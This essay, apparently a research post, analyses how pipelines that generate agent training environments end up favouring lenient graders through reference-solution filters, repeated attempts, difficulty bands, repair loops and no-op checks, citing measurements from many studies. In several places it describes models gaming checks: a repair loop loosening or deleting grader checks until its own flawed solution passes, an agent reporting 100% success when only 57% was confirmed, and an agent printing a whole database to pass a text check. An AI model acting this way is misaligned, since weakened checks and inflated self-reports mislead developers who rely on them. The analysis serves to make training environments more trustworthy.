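Hard tasks probably have both more flawed references and more lenient graders, because a model that misses a requirement when writing the reference may also miss it when writing the grader. Suppose references are correct in 80% of tasks with accurate graders but only 50% of tasks with lenient ones, and that a = 0.5. The filter then keeps 80% of the tasks with accurate graders and 75% of those with lenient ones, which slightly lowers the overall share of lenient graders. Among tasks of equal difficulty,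 the filter still favors lenient graders, by a factor of 1.5 if c = 0.5 for both kinds.

Using different models to write the reference solution and the grader does not guarantee that their errors are independent. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested programs that three language models wrote for combinatorial problems, such as scheduling under constraints. In one setting, where the programs called a standard constraint solver, all three models failed on four problems, each of which accounted for at least 100 wrong results. The paper attributes these failures to problem statements with ambiguous output formats or long lists of constraints. A second model writing the grader for such a problem could easily misread the same statement.

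*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a setup with even less separation, in which one model writes the instruction, the grader, an example solution and three examples of failure. The paper warns that false passes and false failures "can easily occur" when this model hallucinates, and it uses the example solution and failures to catch them. But an example from the same model may contain the same hallucination.

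Human-written tasks have the problem too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of software changes, describes a task whose instruction is to report an application's name, falling back on the name of the application's folder. Two of the tested agents used the fallback and reported "Sample.app". The test requires "Sample" because the reference patch strips ".app", a step the instruction doesn't mention. A solution that follows the instruction therefore fails even though the reference passes.

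### How often reference solutions are wrong

The size of the bias depends on c, but error rates for references before filtering are hard to find for any environment pipeline. Developers tend to report how many candidates survive and how difficult the survivors are. For example, *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) generated machine-learning research tasks and kept the 555 of 914 candidates on which GPT-5 could complete a run without an exception and receive a finite score. An evaluation script that computed the wrong metric could pass this filter as easily as a correct one. The paper also reports that GPT-5 improved on the supplied baseline at least once in 64.9% of the tasks, but this measures difficulty, not whether the scores are correct.

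*CodeMidas* (2026) checks correctness more closely, using a reviewing agent that reads solution attempts alongside the task statement, the grader and the reference solution, and flags wrong passes and wrong failures. The flags apply only to the attempts, so measuring the error rate of the reference solutions would need a separate review.

Reference solutions sometimes contain errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, lists these errors as a separate category of defect with three types: wrong logic, wrong data handling and format mismatches. The closest evidence on how often such errors occur comes from solutions that models wrote for other purposes.

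In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, DeepSeek-V3.2's plain Python programs gave wrong results on 739 of 2,565 problem instances, or 28.8%. That is close to the 30% in the worked example, though this rate counts problem instances, and several instances can share one faulty program. The paper also audited 750 wrong results from the setting with the constraint solver, and in 38% of them the program had left out a constraint. The program ran and the solver reported an optimal answer, without any error message about the omission. Only a grader that checks the missing constraint will fail these near-misses.

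*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) studied a case closer to agent work, in which agents had to run program-analysis tools on software projects and decide for themselves whether they had succeeded. Mini-SWE-Agent, a general-purpose coding agent, reported success on 100% of the tasks when it ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, but manual checks confirmed only 57%. In the notation above, c was 0.57 and a was 1, because the agent's own check passed every wrong result. It therefore passed 1.75 times as many solutions as an accurate check would have. Across several underlying models, the same agent's confirmed success rate ranged from 9% to 63%.

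*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) also found a gap between agents' own checks and an independent evaluation, in programs for simulating physical structures. It analyzed 249 failed submissions because some had passed the agents' own checks. This is evidence that such cases exist in technical work, but it does not provide a value for c.

None of these figures applies directly to reference solutions. A reference's author may know the expected end state, or may write the solution before the instruction, as in the pipeline of Li and colleagues. The instruction can then describe whatever the solution does, which should raise c even for a complicated task. A value of 0.7 is plausible for demanding tasks, but it is still an assumption.

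### Strong models and hard tasks

Under the formula, the bias almost disappears when c is close to 1, and one could object that models are now good enough for that. The table shows the results for the 1,000 environments at different values of c, with everything else unchanged.

| c | Odds factor, partly lenient (a = 0.8) | Odds factor, vacuous (a = 1) | Lenient share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
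| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 43.1% |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 44.0% |
| 0.7 | 1.34 | 1.43 | 50.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 58.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.87 | 3.33 | 69.4% |

Removing the graders that reject everything already gives 42.9%. For easy tasks and a strong author (c = 0.95), the preference for leniency adds only about one point, so the objection is right in that case. At c = 0.3, the preference adds more than 26 points.

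Competition programming shows how quickly the effect can grow with difficulty. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write ten test inputs per problem and took the expected outputs from human-written solutions. Such tests can be too loose, but they should rarely contain the solver's own mistake. He and colleagues then compared the tests' verdicts on model-written programs with official verdicts, using a difficulty scale on which level 1 is for beginners and level 7 is for national olympiads.

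We can estimate the odds factor directly from their published rates. Dividing the share of correct programs that pass by the share of passing programs that are correct gives the number of programs passed per correct program, which would be 1 for an ideal grader.

| Difficulty | Passing GPT-4o programs that are correct | Odds factor, GPT-4o | Odds factor, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.00 | 1.12 |
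| 2 | 94.4% | 1.05 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 82.7% | 1.13 | 2.63 |
| 4 and above | 47.3% | 2.11 | 11.92 |

With GPT-4o as the solver, the loose tests have no advantage over an ideal grader on the easiest problems and a twofold advantage on the hardest. The small Qwen model reaches a twofold advantage at level 2. Its last figure is probably based on very few correct programs, so the exact value means little. Both models are old, and a current model would solve many problems that GPT-4o could not. With better solvers, the bias should become large only on harder problems.

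Hard problems may also raise a, because flaws in their solutions are easier to miss. He et al. give the example of summing the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program that follows each path separately is fast on random trees, which are shallow, but too slow on a long chain, where each node has only one child. A grader that uses only random trees will pass this program.

More capable models may also be more likely to copy a solution's errors into the tests they write from it. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 4.6% of the tests that reasoning models wrote from faulty code required the bug, compared with 2.9% for the other models. The models that wrote the most tests that caught bugs when given correct code also tended to write the most tests that required bugs when given faulty code. This correlation (0.90) partly reflects how many tests each model wrote, but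 the percentages are also correlated (0.72).

Developers have a reason to seek out hard tasks, where the objection is weakest, because an agent learns little from a task it solves every time. Prime Intellect's hardest tier, for instance, includes only tasks that a second model usually fails. But a task that is hard for the agent can still be easy for the reference's author, who may be a stronger model or may have built the starting state around a known solution. The bias is large only where the author struggles too, and we can't tell how often that happens from pass rates for the trained agent or a second model.

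## How repeated attempts and repair loops change the selection

A filter that uses a single reference solution rejects an environment with an accurate grader whenever that solution is flawed. Many pipelines instead sample several attempts from a model, called the solver, and keep the environment if at least one passes. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, used 16 attempts. An environment with an accurate grader then needs only one correct attempt to be kept.

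Let c now be the chance that one attempt is correct, and a the chance that a grader passes a wrong attempt. If the grader passes all correct work, an attempt passes with probability s = c + a(1 − c), the same expression as for a single reference. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k passes is:

```
1 − (1 − s)^k
```

Repeated attempts nearly eliminate a lenient grader's advantage. With c = 0.3, an accurate grader survives 30% of the time with one attempt and 99.7% of the time with 16, so a lenient grader can do almost no better. The partly lenient grader (a = 0.8) is 2.87 times as likely to survive as an accurate one with one attempt, but only 1.003 times as likely with 16.

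### Tasks that are impossible as stated

That calculation assumes a correct attempt is possible. Suppose the container for the customer task lacks customers_b.csv. No agent can know the missing records, so the accurate grader fails every attempt and the pipeline rightly discards the environment. The partly lenient grader checks only the path and the columns. In some attempts the agent will stop and report the missing file, but an attempt that writes only the records from customers_a.csv will pass. The pipeline keeps the environment after a single pass.

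If attempts at an impossible task pass 5% of the time, the filter has a 56% chance of keeping the environment with 16 attempts and a 99.4% chance with 100. Extra attempts make the filter more likely to keep both solvable tasks with accurate graders and impossible tasks with lenient ones, so the net effect depends on how many candidate tasks are impossible.

The table uses an invented pool of 1,000 candidates, of which 600 are solvable, with c = 0.3, and 400 are impossible. In both groups, 30% of the graders are lenient, with a = 0.05, and the rest are accurate.

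| | 1 attempt | At least 1 of 16 | At least 1 of 100 | At least 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, accurate grader: chance of surviving | 30% | 99.7% | 100% | 61.7% |
| Solvable, lenient grader: chance of surviving | 33.5% | 99.9% | 100% | 70.5% |
| Impossible, accurate grader: chance of surviving | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Impossible, lenient grader: chance of surviving | 5% | 56.0% | 99.4% | 1.2% |
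| Lenient graders among survivors | 34.5% | 37.1% | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| Impossible tasks among survivors | 3.1% | 10.1% | 16.6% | 0.4% |

Going from one attempt to 100 raises the lenient share from 34.5% to 41.6%, and the impossible tasks cause the whole rise. Without them, the share would be back at about 30% by 16 attempts. Lenient environments with impossible tasks are also worse for training than ordinary lenient ones, because they reward an agent for inventing a plausible result when it should report that the task can't be done.

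### Attempts that repeat the same mistake

Attempts by one model at one task are not independent. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) compared two ways of fixing failed programs on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks. Giving the model a trace (a record of how the failed program ran) repaired 299 tasks, while sampling a new program repaired 227. According to the paper, this is because a capable model sampled again without feedback tends to write the same wrong program.

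For solvable tasks, correlation between attempts brings back the bias toward lenient graders that repeated attempts would otherwise remove. In the extreme case, a solver gets 30% of tasks right on every attempt and the rest wrong on every attempt. An accurate grader then passes the filter 30% of the time, however large k is, and a lenient grader can regain its full single-reference advantage. In Gandhi and colleagues' results, o3 passed either all or none of its attempts on about three quarters of the candidates, which is closer to this extreme than to 16 independent attempts with the same success rate on every candidate.

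Correlation between attempts on the same impossible task makes at least one pass less likely. Suppose a lenient grader passes half of the attempts on one impossible task in ten and none on the other nine. The average pass rate is still 5%, but only 10% of these environments survive the filter after 16 attempts, compared with 56% if attempts were independent. So the 56% and 99.4% above are better read as upper limits for a 5% average.

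Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) show in *APIFlow-Bench* how much correlation between models can affect the interpretation of repeated failures. The benchmark, from the software company Postman, tests agents on long sequences of calls to web services. They ran 19 models five times each on 226 chains of subtasks, and all 95 attempts failed on 18 of the chains. If the 19 models are treated as independent, these failures are consistent with up to a 14.6% chance that a model passes such a chain at least once in five tries. But the models come from only about seven separate training pipelines, and counting those instead raises the limit to 34.8%.

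### Requiring more than one pass

A pipeline can also require several passes. If wrong attempts at an impossible task pass 5% of the time, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass, but only a 1.2% chance of producing at least three. Wan and colleagues admit a subtask if at least three of a solver's ten attempts pass (their abstract says more than three). The solver comes from a weaker tier than the model that wrote the tasks, because models from the same tier as the task writer passed too often to leave any headroom.

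The 1.2% figure again assumes independence, and here correlation lets more impossible tasks through. In the example where one impossible task in ten has a 50% pass rate, 9.5% of the impossible tasks get at least three passes in ten attempts. Requiring several passes removes graders that occasionally accept a wrong solution, but it does little about graders that consistently miss the same requirement.

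Retries also make the filter easier to pass. When a subtask fails in *APIFlow-Bench*, another model revises it using the records of the failed attempts, for up to three rounds by default. An impossible task then has four chances to pass. Even if the revisions changed nothing, its 1.2% chance of passing would grow to about 4.5%. Wan and colleagues kept no statistics on how many subtasks passed at each stage, so the actual effect is unknown.

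The greater harm is to hard but valid tasks. If the solver succeeds 10% of the time, an accurate grader survives the rule of one pass in 16 with probability 81%, but the rule of three in ten with probability only 7%. A grader that also passes 30% of wrong attempts has an overall pass rate of 37% and survives the stricter rule 78% of the time, making it about 11 times as likely to survive as the accurate grader. The ratio would be 3.7 with one reference and 1.2 with one pass in 16. The stricter rule removes most impossible tasks but favors lenient graders more strongly among the hardest valid ones, and a weaker solver moves more tasks into that group.

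No threshold avoids this trade-off entirely, because a valid task that the solver completes 5% of the time produces the same pass counts as an impossible task with a 5% false-accept rate. To tell them apart, a person or another program has to check what the solver did in the passing attempts.

### Which lenient graders a difficulty band removes

Many pipelines also cap the pass rate to exclude tasks that are too easy. *ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) generated tasks in which an agent writes programs that call tools. Each task comes in four versions with increasing amounts of data, and DeepSeek V4 Pro makes eight attempts at each version. A task stays only if its pass rate is above 0 and below 0.8 on every version, or one to six passes out of eight. This filter removed 35 of 250 candidates.

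In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a wider pass-rate band for reasoning puzzles, strictly between 0 and 1. They take a rate of 0 as a sign that the environment is too hard, underspecified or overly strict, and a rate of 1 as a sign that it is too easy or overly permissive. On that reading, the upper limit should exclude lenient graders, and it does exclude the extreme cases, because a grader that passes everything produces a rate of 1.

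Milder leniency has a different effect. The next table shows the results of requiring one to six passes out of eight for a single version of a hard task and a single version of a medium one.

| Grader | Wrong attempts passed | Kept, hard task (c = 0.1) | Kept, medium task (c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0% | 57% | 89% |
| Moderately lenient | 30% | 97% | 70% |
| Very lenient | 90% | 16% | 4% |
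| Vacuous | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty band is more likely to keep the medium task when its grader is accurate, because leniency pushes the pass rate toward the upper limit. It is more likely to keep the hard task when the grader is moderately lenient, because the solver would otherwise often fail eight times, and leniency raises the pass rate to the middle of the band. A difficulty band therefore selects for pass rate, and a very hard task with a lenient grader can fall within it just as a moderately hard task with an accurate grader can.

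Li, He and colleagues require a pass on every version of a task, which makes an impossible task less likely to be accepted. With a 5% false-accept rate, an impossible task gets at least one pass in eight attempts about 34% of the time. If the attempts are independent, this happens on all four versions only 1.3% of the time. The actual rate is probably higher because the versions share an instruction and a grader.

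Shi and colleagues go beyond filtering by also training the model that writes the environments. For environments that pass the mechanical checks, the model's reward is highest when the current solver's pass rate is 30%. If a valid puzzle has a pass rate of 2%, a slightly looser grader would increase the model's reward. The checks, which include feeding the grader altered and malformed answers, limit how far this can go, but the model still has an incentive to change the grader that a filter alone would not create.

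### Repair loops as optimization

A repair loop can create new graders, while a filter can only select among those a model has already written. In the loop, a model edits the solution, the grader or both until the solution passes. The model is therefore editing to produce the same pass that the filter uses as evidence about the environment.

Take the customer task with the accurate grader and the flawed script, which fails because it keeps customer 1's January record instead of the June one. One repair corrects the comparison in the solution:

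```python
# Before
if old is None or row["updated_at"] < old["updated_at"]:
# After
if old is None or row["updated_at"] > old["updated_at"]:
```

Another leaves the solution alone and makes the grader compare only the customer IDs:

```python
# Before
return header == COLUMNS and sorted(rows) == sorted(LATEST)
# After
return header == COLUMNS and sorted(r[0] for r in rows) == ["1", "2", "3"]
```

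Both repairs end the loop. The edited grader passes the flawed script and every later submission that keeps the wrong record. It still fails a no-op, an empty file and a file with duplicates, so it looks reasonable. The model could also have replaced the expected June record with the January one, and the grader would then share the script's error rather than merely being lenient.

Many model-written graders are too strict, so a model is often right to loosen one. But the loop stops at the same point whether the edit removed an unjustified check or a necessary one.

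In the previous section's example, with c = 0.7, the plain filter discarded 120 accurate graders because their references were flawed, and 50.7% of the surviving graders were lenient. A repair loop keeps those 120 environments, so 700 survive, leaving aside those whose graders reject everything. If the model always corrects the solution, 42.9% of the surviving graders are lenient, the same as before filtering, so there is no selection bias. If it always loosens the grader, the share is 60%. The loop produces a smaller share of lenient graders than the plain filter only if it loosens fewer than about 46% of those 120 graders.

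### Why loosening the grader is often easier

In the customer task, either repair takes one line. In a longer program, the model first has to find the fault, while deleting a failed check still takes one line. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) measured how well models repair their own code when the tests don't change. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of wrong outputs on HumanEval and 63% on MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. Flawed references also usually produce wrong outputs. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, wrong outputs made up 79% of the failures that the baseline system left on BigCodeBench. Their share of all errors during repair rose from 46.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model to 55.0% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

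A model that can edit only the solution often fails to reach a pass, but one that can also edit the grader can always reach a pass by weakening the checks. Models don't necessarily do this, since a capable model may comply when prompted to keep every check. But the stopping rule itself gives them no reason to prefer the harder work of fixing the solution.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes such a loop. An agent collects data, writes tools for a task, and proposes a simple version of the task with a solution and a grader, both in Python. If the solution fails, the agent revises "the solution or verification functions" until it passes. The agent then makes the task harder in steps, updating both functions each time, so the grader could become more lenient at each step. Afterward, DeepSeek-AI kept only the tasks with non-zero pass@100, meaning at least one of 100 attempts passed.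 This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

The example task in DeepSeek-AI's report is a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels, restaurants or attractions. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan together and each have a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. DeepSeek-AI chose such tasks because a valid plan is hard to find and easy to check, which is good for training and should make most graders fairly accurate at first. In a repair loop, though, the difficulty of finding a valid plan favors weakening the grader. If the reference plan spends 400 yuan on restaurants, deleting the spending limit from the grader is easier than searching for another plan that meets every condition.

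The filter on 100 attempts would not undo that deletion. It removes tasks whose graders are so strict that no attempt passes, but loosening a grader only makes a pass more likely. Scores on 50 randomly chosen tasks are some evidence against extreme leniency. The model that DeepSeek-AI had used for the synthesis scored 12%, and the best closed model scored 62%. A grader that checks nothing would pass nearly every attempt, so at most about 12% of the sampled tasks could have had one. The scores don't rule out smaller faults. A grader that wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts is compatible with a 12% score, and it would let an impossible task survive 100 independent attempts almost every time.

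*ProgAgent* lets the loop edit even more, including the data, the tools, the instruction and the grader. This extra freedom is not always harmful. If the model changes the instruction to ask for the earliest record, it creates a different task whose solution and grader can both be right. Li, He and colleagues also add an audit, in which another agent writes its own solution for the largest version and compares the grader with the instruction. Both agents run on Claude Opus 4.6, so they may overlook the same requirement.

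### What measurements of repair exist

No one appears to have published a count of how often a loop that can edit either side loosens the grader. The nearest measurement is in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had models write test suites for short Python problems. The suites rejected most correct programs. Keeping only the suites that accepted a program known to be correct left between 5% and 39% of them, depending on which model wrote them. Of the weakest model's remaining suites, 43% were vacuous, so a solvability filter can leave many bad graders even when the reference solution is correct.

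Chen and colleagues then repaired the suites by running a correct reference program and replacing each wrong expected value with the program's output. This produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites. The repaired suites still caught at least 94% of wrong programs, and none of the weakest author's suites were vacuous. Repair can therefore improve a grader considerably, but this procedure changed only expected values, so no model could delete a check, and it took those values from a program known to be correct. If the flawed customer script were the reference, the same procedure would write the January record into the grader.

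An experiment with the opposite goal suggests that a repair loop's goal determines whether its graders become too strict or too lenient. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, had a model repair the graders of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks to block submissions that cheat. In one version, they accepted a repair only after a review that rejects edits which weaken a check without replacing it, a replay of known good solutions, and a fresh solution attempt. Claude Opus 5 could then still solve 98.0% of the tasks honestly. Without those conditions, the figure was 88.2%, because repairs meant only to reject bad work began to reject good work too. A loop meant only to make one solution pass creates an incentive for leniency instead. The same review addresses this, because deleting the date comparison from the customer grader would count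 as weakening a check.

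## What requiring trivial submissions to fail removes and leaves

A pipeline can combine the solvability filter with a trivial-submission check. Under this paired rule, it keeps an environment only if the grader passes the reference solution and fails trivial submissions. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, generate command-line tasks from public skill packages, which teach agents particular procedures, and state the rule as a formula. In code, it is:

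```python
keep = (
    environment_builds
    and not grader(starting_state)
    and reference_solution_runs
    and grader(final_state)
)
```

Here the starting state is the untouched container, and the final state is what the reference solution leaves behind.

Of the five graders for the customer task, the rule keeps the accurate, over-strict and partly lenient ones if the reference is the correct script. If the reference is the flawed script, which keeps each customer's oldest record, the rule keeps only the partly lenient grader and the one that shares the script's mistake. Both reject a no-op submission because merged.csv doesn't exist yet, regardless of whether they check the dates properly.

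It is especially easy for a flawed reference to pass in pipelines such as *FACET*, where the model writes the grader after seeing both the starting state and the reference's final state.

### Why the rule is worth having

Shi, Wang and colleagues apply the paired rule by running the grader in two clean containers. They require a reward of 0 in the first, where the solution has not been run, and a reward of 1 in the second, where it has. Neither run needs a model call, and nobody has to label the untouched state, because it is wrong by definition if the task requires any change.

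If a pipeline doesn't repair environments, the order of the checks doesn't affect which ones survive, so it can run the cheaper check first. Gandhi and colleagues test the untouched container before running 16 attempts by o3.

The check removes the graders with the worst reward signals. A vacuous grader gives an agent the same reward whether it merges the customer files or stops immediately. Training on it wastes attempts and may encourage the agent to stop early. A solvability filter alone, such as the one Wu and colleagues use in *Envs-FORGE*, would keep an environment with this kind of grader.

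The check can also reveal faults outside the grader. If a model tests its solution while building the container and leaves merged.csv behind, even an accurate grader will pass the untouched state. The check also limits how much repair loops can loosen a grader. Shi, Wang and colleagues repeat both runs from clean containers after each repair, so a repair is incomplete if the grader now passes the untouched state.

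The number of vacuous graders to remove depends on what generates them. In the terminal tasks tested by Zhang and colleagues, graders from the seven general-purpose harnesses rejected the no-op on 64% to 94% of tasks, depending on the harness. Missing verdicts counted as failures to reject, so at most about 6% of the best harness's graders passed a no-op.

### The 1,000 environments after both checks

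In the earlier example with c = 0.7, the solvability filter kept 568 of 1,000 environments: 280 with accurate graders, 188 with partly lenient ones and 100 with vacuous ones. The trivial-submission check removes the 100 environments with vacuous graders. This lowers the share of environments with lenient graders from 50.7% to 40.2%, and the share with a flawed reference from 13.7% to 10.3%.

If every reference had been correct, the two checks would have kept 400 accurate and 200 partly lenient graders, for a lenient share of 33.3%. The remaining difference of about seven percentage points comes from flawed references that partly lenient graders pass and accurate graders fail.

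The table repeats the calculation for other values of c.

| c | Lenient share, solvability filter only | Lenient share, both checks | Flawed references, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 43.1% | 33.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 44.0% | 34.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.7 | 50.7% | 40.2% | 10.3% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 47.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.3 | 69.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% |

Requiring trivial submissions to fail lowers the lenient share by about ten points in every row. That is enough when references are nearly always correct, because it brings the share close to 33.3%. At c = 0.3, this check and the solvability filter together leave a larger lenient share than the filter alone leaves at c = 0.5.

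The ten-point drop depends on the invented number of vacuous graders. If the original pool had 30 of them instead of 100, the lenient share at c = 0.7 would be 43.8% before the second check, and that check would lower it by less than four points. The share after both checks would be 40.2% however many vacuous graders the model wrote.

### What "removing the bias" could mean

There are at least three results that a developer might have in mind when claiming that the paired rule removes the bias:

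- **Equal survival:** lenient and accurate graders survive equally often.
- **No lenient survivors:** every grader that remains is accurate.
- **No flawed references:** no environment gets in through a reference that breaks the task.

The rule achieves none of these in the example, but it can appear to achieve equal survival. The next table gives the odds of lenient to accurate graders at each stage, with c = 0.7.

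| Graders compared with accurate ones | Generated | After solvability filter | After both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lenient graders | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| Partly lenient graders only | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The odds in the first row end lower than they began only because the trivial-submission check removes vacuous graders. The bias toward partly lenient graders remains, since they still survive 94% of the time, compared with 70% for accurate graders. The check can't change these rates because both kinds of grader fail trivial submissions.

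To see whether the bias is gone, a developer therefore has to compare accurate graders with lenient graders that also reject trivial submissions. Comparing the overall share of lenient graders before and after filtering can hide the bias.

Equal survival is also a weak goal by itself. With 16 independent attempts per task, as in the previous section, partly lenient and accurate graders survive almost equally often even at c = 0.3. But nearly all the partly lenient graders survive, and about 65% of the attempts they pass are wrong. Correcting every reference by hand would equalize survival but leave all 200 partly lenient graders in the example.

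Flawed reference solutions do direct harm when a model learns by imitating them. In reinforcement learning, the grader supplies the reward and the reference solution is no longer used, so lenient graders that pass the filter matter more.

### A picture with a cut-off

Suppose we could rate every submission from 0, where the agent has done nothing, to 1, where the work is fully correct. A grader passes every submission at or above its cut-off. An accurate grader has a cut-off of 1, and a vacuous grader has a cut-off of 0.

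The trivial-submission check requires a cut-off above 0, and the solvability filter requires one no higher than the reference's level. If the reference is at 0.9, together they allow any cut-off above 0 and up to 0.9, so they reject the accurate grader. If the reference is fully correct, they allow any cut-off above 0, including 1.

In either case, a grader with a cut-off of 0.1 passes as easily as one with a cut-off of 0.8. The rule removes graders that require nothing, but it doesn't favor graders that require most of the work over those that require very little.

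The wrong submissions that agents make in training are often near the top of this scale. Shi, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt about 6,000 of their tasks, whose graders average 23 tests each. It passed 89.4% of the tests but succeeded in only 20.9% of its runs. Of the failed runs, 54% failed just one or two tests. The number of failed tests is only a rough measure of quality, since one test can cover a critical requirement and one mistake can fail several tests. It also misses any requirement the grader doesn't test. Still, most of these failed runs look much more like near-misses than no-ops, and the paired rule doesn't test how a grader handles near-misses.

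The same paper has some direct evidence of graders that pass incomplete work. In one experiment, a model wrote each task's instruction, solution and grader in a single call, for 96 tasks. Of the 95 tasks that had incomplete solutions to test, nine had a grader that passed one. Before any repair, 45 tasks had a working reference solution and 36 passed every validation step. That difference is also nine, which suggests that about a fifth of the tasks with a working reference solution had a grader that passed incomplete work. The paper does not report whether any of those nine graders would also have passed the untouched state. Fewer than one in ten tasks in the comparison groups had an incomplete solution to test, so the experiment can't show whether other ways of writing the grader do better.

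The cut-off picture doesn't hold when a task has several requirements, because they don't lie on one scale. In the customer task, one grader might check only that each customer appears once, and another only that customer 1's June record is in the file. The file with duplicates passes only the second grader, and the file with the oldest records passes only the first, so no single ranking of the two files fits both graders.

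This affects which graders a flawed reference favors. The script that keeps the oldest records favors the grader that counts customers over the one that checks for the June record, though neither grader is looser overall. If references tend to make the same kind of mistake, the surviving graders will tend to miss it, even if they are strict about everything else.

### What counts as trivial

A grader can also fail one trivial submission and pass another. In the guided-wave localization task from *Veritas*, OpenCode's grader failed an empty solution file but passed the untouched placeholder, which always returns the center of the damaged plate.

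Twelve sensors form a ring on a plate 0.4 meters square. Each sensor in turn sends an ultrasonic wave and the other 11 record it, so one inspection gives 132 signals. Damage mainly changes the signals that pass near it. The agent receives one inspection of the healthy plate and writes a function that takes any inspection and returns the position of the damage. The official test runs the function on seven hidden inspections of damaged plates with other sensor layouts and requires an error of at most 2 centimeters on each.

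OpenCode's grader ran the submitted function on the healthy inspection and two subsets of it. None contained damage, so the grader had no correct position to compare with the placeholder's answer. Graders from two other general-purpose harnesses, Terminus 2 and Gemini CLI, also passed the placeholder.

A pipeline that used an empty file as its only trivial submission would keep this environment, while one that ran the grader on the untouched state would discard it. If the task had started without a solution file, the untouched state would also have failed, and the grader would have passed both checks. So whether the check rejects a grader depends partly on what is in the starting container.

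A well-formed placeholder is a harder test of a grader than an empty file because it passes every format check. For the customer task, a comparable placeholder would be a merged.csv with the right header and no rows. The partly lenient grader rejects an empty file but would pass this one. Pipelines could write such placeholders for tasks that start without one, though this takes some knowledge of the required format.

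The *Veritas* grader for the plate task took a better approach. It simulated damage at three known points by adding a delayed copy of the signal on nearby paths, and required an error of at most 3 centimeters. The points are at least 8 centimeters apart, so a function that always returns the same position can't pass. But the grader may be lenient toward near-misses. Its tolerance is looser than the official one, and it tests only the supplied layout, so a method that works only for that layout might pass.

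A pipeline also has to act on what the check finds. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a vacuous grader could be rewritten once, and if the rewrite also failed the check, the harness delivered the original. This makes sense in a study that measures the graders each harness produces, but in a training pipeline it would let vacuous graders through.

Other projects use broader or stricter definitions:

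- *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, tests its graders with empty deliveries and with reports that state results without delivering the files behind them. The graders rejected all of these.
- *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long tasks into segments and runs each segment's checks before that segment's work. The checks reported a failure in 601 of 602 cases.
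- *TerminalWorld* requires every test in the grader to fail on the untouched state, while *FACET* requires only an overall verdict of fail.

The *TerminalWorld* version can expose a useless test that a stricter test would otherwise hide. In the customer task, a test that searches the whole folder for the right header would fail this check even if another test compared every row of merged.csv.

A stricter check on trivial submissions can also make a grader more lenient toward side effects. A test that the two input files are still intact passes before the agent does anything, so the check would reject it unless the author combined it with another requirement. Without that test, an agent that deleted both input files after merging them would pass. The paper does not report how often this happens. *TerminalWorld* also runs truncated reference solutions, because the no-op run shows only that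 a task is not trivial.

### When the right answer is to change nothing

The paired rule assumes that every task requires a change. Suppose the task is to make sure merged.csv holds the latest record for each customer, and the file already does. An accurate grader should pass the untouched container, so the trivial-submission check would discard the environment as if the grader were vacuous.

Customer service has many tasks of this kind, because an agent often has to refuse a request. In τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated airline and retail customers, the grader compares the final database with the expected one and sometimes checks for required text in the agent's messages. When company policy forbids the requested change, the expected database is the same as the starting one.

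*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a slightly lower figure for retail, 5 of 115 tasks. Zhang and colleagues found 24 airline tasks in the successor, τ²-bench, whose reference solution makes no change to the database. In 23 of them, the grader checked nothing else, so an agent that did nothing received full marks.

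These refusal tasks are legitimate, but their graders give the same score to an agent that explains the refusal and one that never answers the customer. Discarding the environments would keep training from rewarding silence, but it would also remove practice at refusing requests, which is part of the job.

One solution is to require visible evidence of the decision, such as a message giving the reason for the refusal, so that a no-op fails. But the grader has to check that evidence carefully. If the required text is only a number such as "4", an agent can pass by printing everything in the database. An agent that did this scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, slightly more than the one that did nothing.

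If a pipeline applies the paired rule to every environment, an agent never earns a training reward for leaving the starting state unchanged. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real software fixes, has the same property because it includes only fixes that make at least one failing test pass.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested what agents do when no change is needed. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench checked by human engineers, and applied the correct fix before the agent started. The agent still received the original bug report, but the right response was to leave the program unchanged, apart from any edits to tests or documentation. Agents running five recent models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

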